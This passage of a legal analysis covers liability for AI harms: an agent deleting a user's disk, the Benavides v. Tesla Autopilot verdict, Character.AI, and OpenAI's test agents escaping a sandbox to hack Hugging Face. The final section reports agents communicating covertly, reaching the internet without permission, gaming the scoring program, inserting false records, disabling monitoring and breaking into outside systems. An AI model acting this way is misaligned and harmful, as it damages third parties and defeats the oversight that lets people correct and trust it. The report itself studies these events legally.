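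A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court takes into account how people will foreseeably use the product, which other products it will connect to, and whether it can learn after sale. Marta lost her disk after asking for a list of duplicates, and it is not hard to establish that people are entitled to expect such a request to leave their data intact. Calling the agent unpredictable helps the manufacturer little because, according to the directive's introduction, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

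Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. If an update disables the confirmation step and the agent then wipes Marta's disk, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the version she bought worked properly.

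Marta still has the burden of proof, but the directive helps her get evidence that only the company has. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

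The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, as when an agent is asked for a list and wipes the disk. If the damage is typical of an established defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult for Marta even with the company's documents, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by using a log to show that a virus deleted the files.

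Under a further defence, for development risks, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product or while the product remained under its control. The test is the knowledge available to anyone, so a company cannot rely on the defence merely because it never ran the right experiment. After the widely publicised deletions of 2025 and 2026, a developer could hardly argue that nobody knew coding agents might delete data against instructions. Member states may also exclude the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

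The €100 cap has no effect because companies cannot limit their liability under the directive by contract. Marta can recover her €1,800, though she may get less if she ignored a clear warning. A student on the cheapest subscription would thus receive more than a company on Replit's $100 plan that lost $500,000.

Her claim also has limits. If she could restore everything from a free backup, she would have no material loss. If the recovery firm failed, a court would struggle to value family photographs, and whether she could get compensation for distress would depend on national law. Her dissertation might also count as professional data if she were a doctoral student with a university salary, as many in Europe are. However, the new directive has dropped the old €500 threshold for property damage, and consumer organisations can combine many small claims. If a fault wiped the disks of 10,000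 private users and each lost €1,800, the manufacturer would be liable for €18 million.

### National laws and a proposal that failed

EU countries must pass laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that an individual cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private business, so Marta could not rely on it directly against a company in a country that misses the deadline. National judges would still have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

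Businesses that lose data must rely on their contracts and on national rules about fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault claims easier to prove, for companies as well as individuals. A court would have presumed the link between a defendant's carelessness and an AI system's output if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, that this had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. Judges could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

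The presumption would have been useful against a company like Cursor, because a claimant has to connect a decision about design or testing to one command that a language model produced. But a coding agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the customer would have had no special right to its logs, and would have got the presumption only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also did not override contracts, so a business on a $20 plan could have proved its case more easily, but the same cap would still have limited what it could recover.

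## A jury apportions blame between a driver and Tesla

A software company can cap what it owes its customers, but the cap does not apply to strangers injured by its product. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot system on crashed in Florida, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Neither had a contract with Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and awarded about $243 million against the company.

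Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Businesses often divide work with AI agents in the same way, with the software doing the task and an employee supervising it. This driver stopped supervising, and the jury had to decide whether he alone was to blame for that.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), about five weeks before the verdict. George McGee had owned his Model S for three months. On 25 April 2019 he was driving on a mostly unlit two-lane road that ended at a T-junction. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The car kept steering, but the screen displayed a warning that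 the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal.

About a minute later McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound an alarm.

McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road. He also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. People can accept responsibility for a task and still expect the software to catch their mistakes.

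### What went to trial

Bloom let two product liability claims go to the jury, design defect and failure to warn. She dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation, the same kind of claim that succeeded against Air Canada, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them. A manufacturing defect claim also failed, because it requires a flaw in the particular car and nobody had shown that McGee's Autopilot differed from Tesla's design. Manufacturing defect claims over most AI agents would face the same problem, because every customer gets a copy of the same software.

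Much of the evidence concerned how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. The car detected whether their hands were on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored its warnings lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, but he found that he could switch Autopilot back on by pulling over and putting the car in park. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

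The plaintiffs also objected to where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot. According to the owner's manual, its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road.

The marketing evidence included a Tesla video with a caption describing the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. McGee did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen the video. But Bloom considered such statements relevant to whether an ordinary driver would recognise the danger of relying on Autopilot.

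The parties also disputed what the car's data showed. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction expert for the plaintiffs, used video marked with the car's detections to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacles in time. Tesla (2025) replied in its post-trial motion that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could not operate the brakes.

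The plaintiffs had also accused Tesla of withholding or destroying crash data. Tesla says Bloom found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, but still let the jury hear how the company had handled the data. Tesla argues that this encouraged the jury to believe in a cover-up, and it wants a new trial partly for that reason.

### When a missing control is a design defect

Florida law has two tests for a defective design, and a claimant can use either. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without that design. Under both tests, the jury must consider what was technically known when the company made the product. The claimant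 must also show that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury.

The plaintiffs proposed changes to particular features of the car, and did not need to design a better one from scratch. Tesla had an answer to each proposal.

| Autopilot in 2019 | Proposed alternative | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on roads that the manual told drivers to avoid | Geofencing, which stops the system from running outside approved roads | Only one 2019 car had it, a hands-free Cadillac that worked differently |
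| Checked for hands on the wheel | A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road | Only four cars had one, and McGee was reckless rather than complacent |
| Let a driver restart it after a strikeout | A week's suspension after three strikeouts | Extra features may have been feasible, but the law did not require them |
| Did not brake for the parked Tahoe | Braking or an alarm for obstacles outside the lane | No 2019 car could do this, and cars might brake for obstacles that weren't there |

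The Cadillac helped the plaintiffs because it showed that a carmaker could build geofencing in 2019. Tesla replied that more than 70 other models had driver assistance without geofencing. That is evidence of what the industry considered reasonable, but it doesn't show that geofencing was impractical. Tesla's better argument is that the Cadillac relied on maps and let drivers take their hands off the wheel, while Autopilot followed lane markings and could work on roads nobody had mapped for it.

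A suspension is harder to dismiss as impractical. The car already counted strikeouts, so a longer suspension would apparently have needed only a new software rule. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on autonomous systems, thought the changes Tesla made in a 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash, because they would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot.

The claim over warnings depended partly on their wording. Messages on the screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention that he might otherwise kill someone. Bloom regarded them as closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention death and serious injury, but McGee had not read it, which would usually defeat the claim under Florida law. Bloom left the claim to the jury because the manual was on the car's touchscreen, where drivers might have had trouble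 finding it. The screen where a person approves an AI agent's action could have the same weakness as the messages McGee saw if it displays "please review" but not what could go wrong.

### Who was driving?

Tesla argues that McGee was the only cause of the crash. For at least the last 20 seconds he had his hands on the wheel and was overriding the cruise control with his foot. The company says no car in existence would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'".

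This is a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked. Tesla's expert tested other 2019 models, and Tesla says the tests showed none could have avoided the crash at that speed. The plaintiffs disputed whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking, but they still had to explain why an ordinary driver would expect the car to override the accelerator.

The argument is weaker against geofencing and suspensions, which would have taken effect before McGee touched the accelerator. Without Autopilot he would have had to steer, giving him a reason to watch the road. The argument is also weaker against a camera. Tesla treats McGee's hands on the wheel as proof that he was in control, but Cummings argued that a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention. Similarly, a click on "approve" doesn't prove that an employee has read what an AI agent is about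 to do.

Even so, the plaintiffs could not prove what McGee would have done in a different car. Their experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings had no study showing that Autopilot makes drivers more likely to reach for dropped objects. Bloom held that an injury can have several legal causes and that the jury could infer from the evidence that a better design would have kept McGee more attentive. That inference is plausible, but it is the weakest part of the case against Tesla.

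Tesla had successfully blamed the driver in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025). *Benavides* was the first of these trials in which the victim was a bystander, so jurors could hold Tesla liable without rewarding a careless driver.

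Criminal law is less suited to dividing blame. *Operational Agency* warns that when an AI system causes harm, liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. Its example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### How the award adds up

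The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, as Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in $243 Million Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Of this, $70 million was for Angulo and the other $59 million was for Benavides Leon's death. Tesla owes only its own 33% share of these compensatory damages:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla's share of the blame does not reduce that sum, so Tesla's total is $242.57 million. McGee's 67% share of the compensatory damages is $86.43 million, which Tesla does not have to pay. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

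Punitive damages require much stronger proof than a product defect claim does. In a Florida case against a carmaker, the plaintiff must show, by clear and convincing evidence, a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Before the trial, Bloom thought a jury could find that Tesla had shown such disregard. After an earlier fatal accident, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not do so, though there was evidence that it could have.

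In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow a claim for punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about Autopilot, because the evidence indicated that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because its record contained less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group supporting Tesla's appeal, argues that the facts of the two cases are much the same. It adds that Tesla had studied drivers' attention and improved its warnings, which is hard to reconcile with near-criminal indifference.

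In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal was still pending that month (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

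The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida law generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla says the cap should be based on its own share of the compensatory damages, not the whole $129 million. It also argues that the US Constitution bars punitive damages here from exceeding compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides also disagreed about how to calculate a cap they had agreed on before the trial.

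| Result of the appeal | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages fall to the size of Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
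| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If the appeals court removes the punitive damages, rejecting the offer will have saved Tesla money, leaving aside interest and legal fees. The possibility of punitive damages therefore matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to settle, or whether to act on a regulator's warning.

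### Does liability discourage safety features?

The US Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations argue that it does. In their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they object that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding several more. A manufacturer could avoid such punishment by leaving out the first technology, and careful drivers would lose its protection.

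This concern is reasonable for emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is near, but less so for the features that let McGee stop paying attention. In its manual, Tesla describes the cruise control as "designed for your driving comfort and convenience" and says it is not a collision-avoidance system. A company that sells a feature for convenience can fairly be asked to manage the inattention that comes with it. Tesla also had a commercial reason to let Autopilot run widely, because it used data from customers' cars to improve the software. Tesla says this improved safety and that geofencing would have reduced the benefit, while the plaintiffs said the company was putting profit before safety.

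### Software without a car

Autopilot came as part of a car, which is clearly a product. An AI agent that a customer uses through a website is harder to classify. The EU's new directive expressly covers software, but US courts have to work from older definitions. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible personal property, includes other things whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, and excludes services.

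US courts have long distinguished a product from the information in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a guidebook to choose which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit refused to treat a risk score for defendants awaiting trial as a product under New Jersey law, because nobody sold the score and it gave judges information and guidance.

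A federal judge applied the distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design and not the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The alleged design faults included failing to check users' ages and lacking a way to exclude indecent content.

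These are missing controls, like Autopilot's missing geofence, but the court ruled before any trial, and its ruling does not bind other courts. In October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the earlier design was defective, and the case will not lead to an appeal that could resolve the question.

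An AI agent that takes actions should be easier to treat as a product than a chatbot is. If an agent opens a valve or places an order, the complaint is about what the software did, which the developer cannot easily describe as an idea. But the developer could still argue that it provides an online service, particularly if it configures the agent separately for each customer.

Suppose an AI agent runs the heating in a block of flats in Florida, and a caretaker must approve each change. The caretaker approves 300 requests a day, most within a second, and the developer can see this in its logs. One approved change causes a carbon monoxide leak that injures a tenant, whose losses come to $900,000. If a court accepts that the agent is a product, the tenant can propose alternative designs much like those in *Benavides*, such as a safety limit that the agent cannot change, or a pause when someone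 approves requests too quickly to have read them. The logs would help show that the developer could foresee the danger.

If the blame were divided as it was between Tesla and McGee, the developer would owe $297,000 and the caretaker's employer $603,000. The landlord might have to reimburse the developer's share under the developer's contract. If the same careless approval had only caused the landlord's rent records to be deleted, the landlord would probably recover very little.

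## OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, set the task and run the agents on its own computers. It was therefore developer, deployer and user at once, and had no careless user to blame, as Tesla could blame a careless driver. But most of the doctrines that could make OpenAI liable fit the case badly, because apparently nobody there intended the break-in and Hugging Face's losses were probably financial. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under two much broader laws.

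### An attack OpenAI did not notice

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It relied on a closed test environment to contain the models.

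The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were mainly looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test.

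The attack began on 11 July and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, states that the AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and METR could not determine why.

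Axios and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give the main dates.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team sees an AI agent using an improvised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
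| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool reports unusual activity on its internal systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own AI agents were responsible |
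| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a slightly different account, based on a talk by OpenAI. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that it had already done so. In both accounts, OpenAI's monitoring failed to reveal the attack while it was happening.

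METR's report is more useful for assessing the scale of the attack than for assessing fault. OpenAI set the dates the report covered and could remove non-public information, and the report covers the weeks before the attack only briefly. The evidence about missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people interpret it, although its admissions are unflattering.

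### A computer crime without an intruder

What the AI agents did would probably have been a crime under the CFAA if a person had done it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated an AI agent as its user's tool. OpenAI was the user here, so on that reasoning OpenAI entered Hugging Face's computers. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and a company's intent has to come from its people. OpenAI's staff wanted the AI agents to attack test software and had tried to keep them off the internet.

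Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that a company could be reckless if it disables a model's safeguards and tests it with some connection to outside networks. But the CFAA provision on recklessness applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

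The two precedents they cite don't remove this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program that spread across university and military computers and did more harm than he expected. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, but he had meant the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker allegedly damaged a customer's car with a remote update it had sent deliberately. Both defendants intended the access, if not the damage, but as far as the public evidence shows, OpenAI intended neither.

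If the on-call staff knew on 27 June that the AI agents were entering other companies' systems and let them carry on, a court might infer intent. Knowing only that an escape was possible would be weaker evidence of intent, especially since judges must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In June 2026 the president ordered prosecutors to prioritise computer crimes committed with AI, but the order cannot change what the statute requires them to prove.

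Hugging Face would have the same problem in a civil suit under the CFAA, because it would have to show that OpenAI violated the statute. The main offence under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap there and asks whether carelessly or recklessly releasing a system that can cause this kind of harm should be an offence.

Vicarious liability also fits an AI agent poorly, because the agent is not an employee. The on-call staff presumably were employees, so OpenAI would ordinarily be liable if they were careless to let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face would then have to prove that their decision, made two weeks before the attack, was negligent.

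### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and courts decide whether to make exceptions based partly on how foreseeable the harm was. In the Singapore working group's story about Alice, the company that built the assistant could argue that it had little connection to the strangers who were hurt. OpenAI would find that harder, since it ran the AI agents itself and had told them to practise hacking.

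Only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. This weakens OpenAI's best argument, that nobody could have predicted hundreds of AI agents working together to attack a company to learn how a test was marked. An AI agent trying to break into software could foreseeably break into the wrong software, and a company that builds a closed test environment has presumably thought about what might get out.

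Expecting attempts to escape is still different from expecting one to succeed. The AI agents used a then-unknown flaw, so in April OpenAI could reasonably have believed that its precautions would work. By late June that belief was much harder to defend, because staff had seen AI agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI itself concluded, though only with hindsight, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

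In *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib suggests that the May discovery of an AI agent getting out of its test environment may have caused so little alarm because OpenAI's staff saw such attempts all the time. This is speculation, but if evidence supported it, it would hurt the company in court, because frequent attempts would make an escape more foreseeable.

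A court could use Learned Hand's formula to decide whether OpenAI was careless. Suppose that pausing the evaluation on 27 June would have cost $2 million and removed a 10% chance of a break-in at another company. If a typical break-in would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000 and the pause looks excessive. If the possible victims include hospitals and banks and the average loss is $30 million, the expected loss is $3 million and OpenAI should have paused. A court should use the range of harm that was foreseeable in June, even if Hugging Face's loss turned out to be small.

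OpenAI says that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. These reports might show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but they also suggest that the danger was well known. Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

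### What AB 316 takes away

Hugging Face would also have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the break-in. Courts sometimes treat a stranger's unexpected crime as the real cause of the harm, which relieves a careless defendant of liability. California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, prevents OpenAI from making a similar argument that it is not liable because its AI agents acted autonomously.

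Under AB 316, OpenAI could not escape responsibility by arguing that the AI agents acted autonomously. Hugging Face would still have to prove every element of negligence, however, and OpenAI could argue that the agents' actions were so strange that no reasonable developer would have guarded against them. The dispute over autonomy would therefore become one about foreseeability, where the warnings of May and June count against OpenAI.

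AB 316 also does not remove the need to prove intent. The CFAA, a federal statute, requires the prosecutor or claimant to prove it, and without that proof OpenAI would not need a defence.

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face's main expense was probably investigating the break-in, replacing credentials and repairing servers. The economic loss rule would make these costs hard to recover in negligence. Hugging Face is in a better position than the shops that lost trade after the California gas leak, because the AI agents entered its own servers. It could argue that the intrusion damaged its property, although the status of data is as unsettled here as it was for the deleted databases.

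OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face might have had an easier claim for breach of contract. Online services usually forbid customers to enter their systems without permission. If Hugging Face's terms did so and covered what OpenAI's AI agents did, Hugging Face could sue without proving intent or carelessness, and the economic loss rule would not apply.

The amount would still have been small compared with the cost and publicity of a lawsuit. If 30 engineers had each spent three weeks on the incident, at $5,000 a week, the bill would have been $450,000. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the AI agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither when the article appeared.

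TechSpot reported that Delangue was not suing, and his public remarks suggest his reason was goodwill more than doubts about the law. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on the day OpenAI took responsibility. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 2 August, he blamed engineers' mistakes. He compared the AI agents to a dishwasher, which runs by itself but causes problems if it leaks or if someone puts in the wrong product. He also wanted such attacks to remain illegal and thought companies should be accountable for them. The lack of malice matters under the CFAA, but it would be no defence to negligence or breach of contract.

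### California calls it a public nuisance

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state avoids several of Hugging Face's legal obstacles because it does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, and it does not have to rely on Hugging Face's losses.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Traditional examples include a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a river. In California, the interference must affect a community or a considerable number of people. Courts decide whether it is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the activity. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

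The other incidents matter because one attack on one company would be weak evidence of harm to the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists incidents involving the software package distributor RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its AI agents entered their systems. The state alleges that in some cases the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. More than 80 incidents is a pattern, but it is not clear from that total how many affected anyone outside OpenAI.

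In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply public nuisance to the marketing of opioids, partly because it found the doctrine unsuited to claims about lawful products. OpenAI's tests look more like a factory's pollution than the marketing of opioids, because the alleged danger came from an activity on the company's own premises. But pollution is usually easier to measure than the risk of a future cyberattack.

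The second claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. To prove deception, the state must show that the statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. OpenAI could answer that it described its aims and never guaranteed that nothing would escape. A specific promise of constant oversight would be harder to defend, particularly if, as the state alleges, staff were not following the company's own policies.

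The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance and change its practices. It also wants the company to give up profits from the practices it challenges, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that it seeks to restore money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found liable. The number of violations would make an enormous difference. If a court counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, the penalties would be

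80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

But the deception claim concerns statements to the public. If a court counted 100,000 misleading communications instead, the maximum penalty for one defendant would be $250 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications it had made in marketing pelvic mesh.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps could help it argue that the court doesn't need to order changes, since an injunction is meant to prevent future harm. But Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that AI agents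 working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

All of this remains to be proved. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December or later. AB 316 may matter less here than its wording suggests. Its bar applies to AI that harmed the plaintiff, and OpenAI could argue that a state acting for the public is in a different position. But Bonta's case is about what OpenAI's managers and engineers decided, and he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

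### Intrusions that nobody noticed

Other developers have had similar incidents. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Cohen and colleagues report that a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no access. According to Axios, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

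Checking whether a test computer is connected to the internet takes very little effort, so a court might well find that Anthropic had been careless. But two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed the break-ins. An organisation that learns of a break-in from the intruder may have spent nothing on it until then, and would struggle to show a loss unless it then had to pay for an investigation.

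Some harm is even harder to price. Suppose an AI agent under test sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, and an officer spends ten minutes reading it before dismissing it. The city has lost a few dollars, but if a detective had believed the tip, an innocent person might have become a suspect, or the victim's family might have had false hope. A negligence claim could hardly compensate the city for that risk.

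### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Salib said in the podcast that AI companies have no duty to disclose such incidents. *California SB 53* (2025) does impose one, but it covers few incidents. Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A California State Assembly analysis lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

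- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer was running a test designed to produce that behaviour.

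Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. SB 53 excludes only deception that a test was designed to produce, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the sort of test OpenAI was running is too broad. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI was trying to make its AI agents deceive it.

In July it was uncertain whether the AI agents had deceived OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. METR's later findings strengthen the case for a duty to report. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false records that the agents had successfully inserted, all on a small scale. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring program, but a developer also relies on those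 records to see what its agents are doing.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. No public evidence suggests that the attack came close to killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. But hundreds of AI agents carried out a coordinated attack without their developer's knowledge, which is some evidence that a worse one is possible. Salib's statement is therefore too strong as a description of the law, though OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report. Kevin Frazier, the podcast's host, pointed out that state reporting laws exist but set high thresholds. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect in January 2027 use the same definition as California's.

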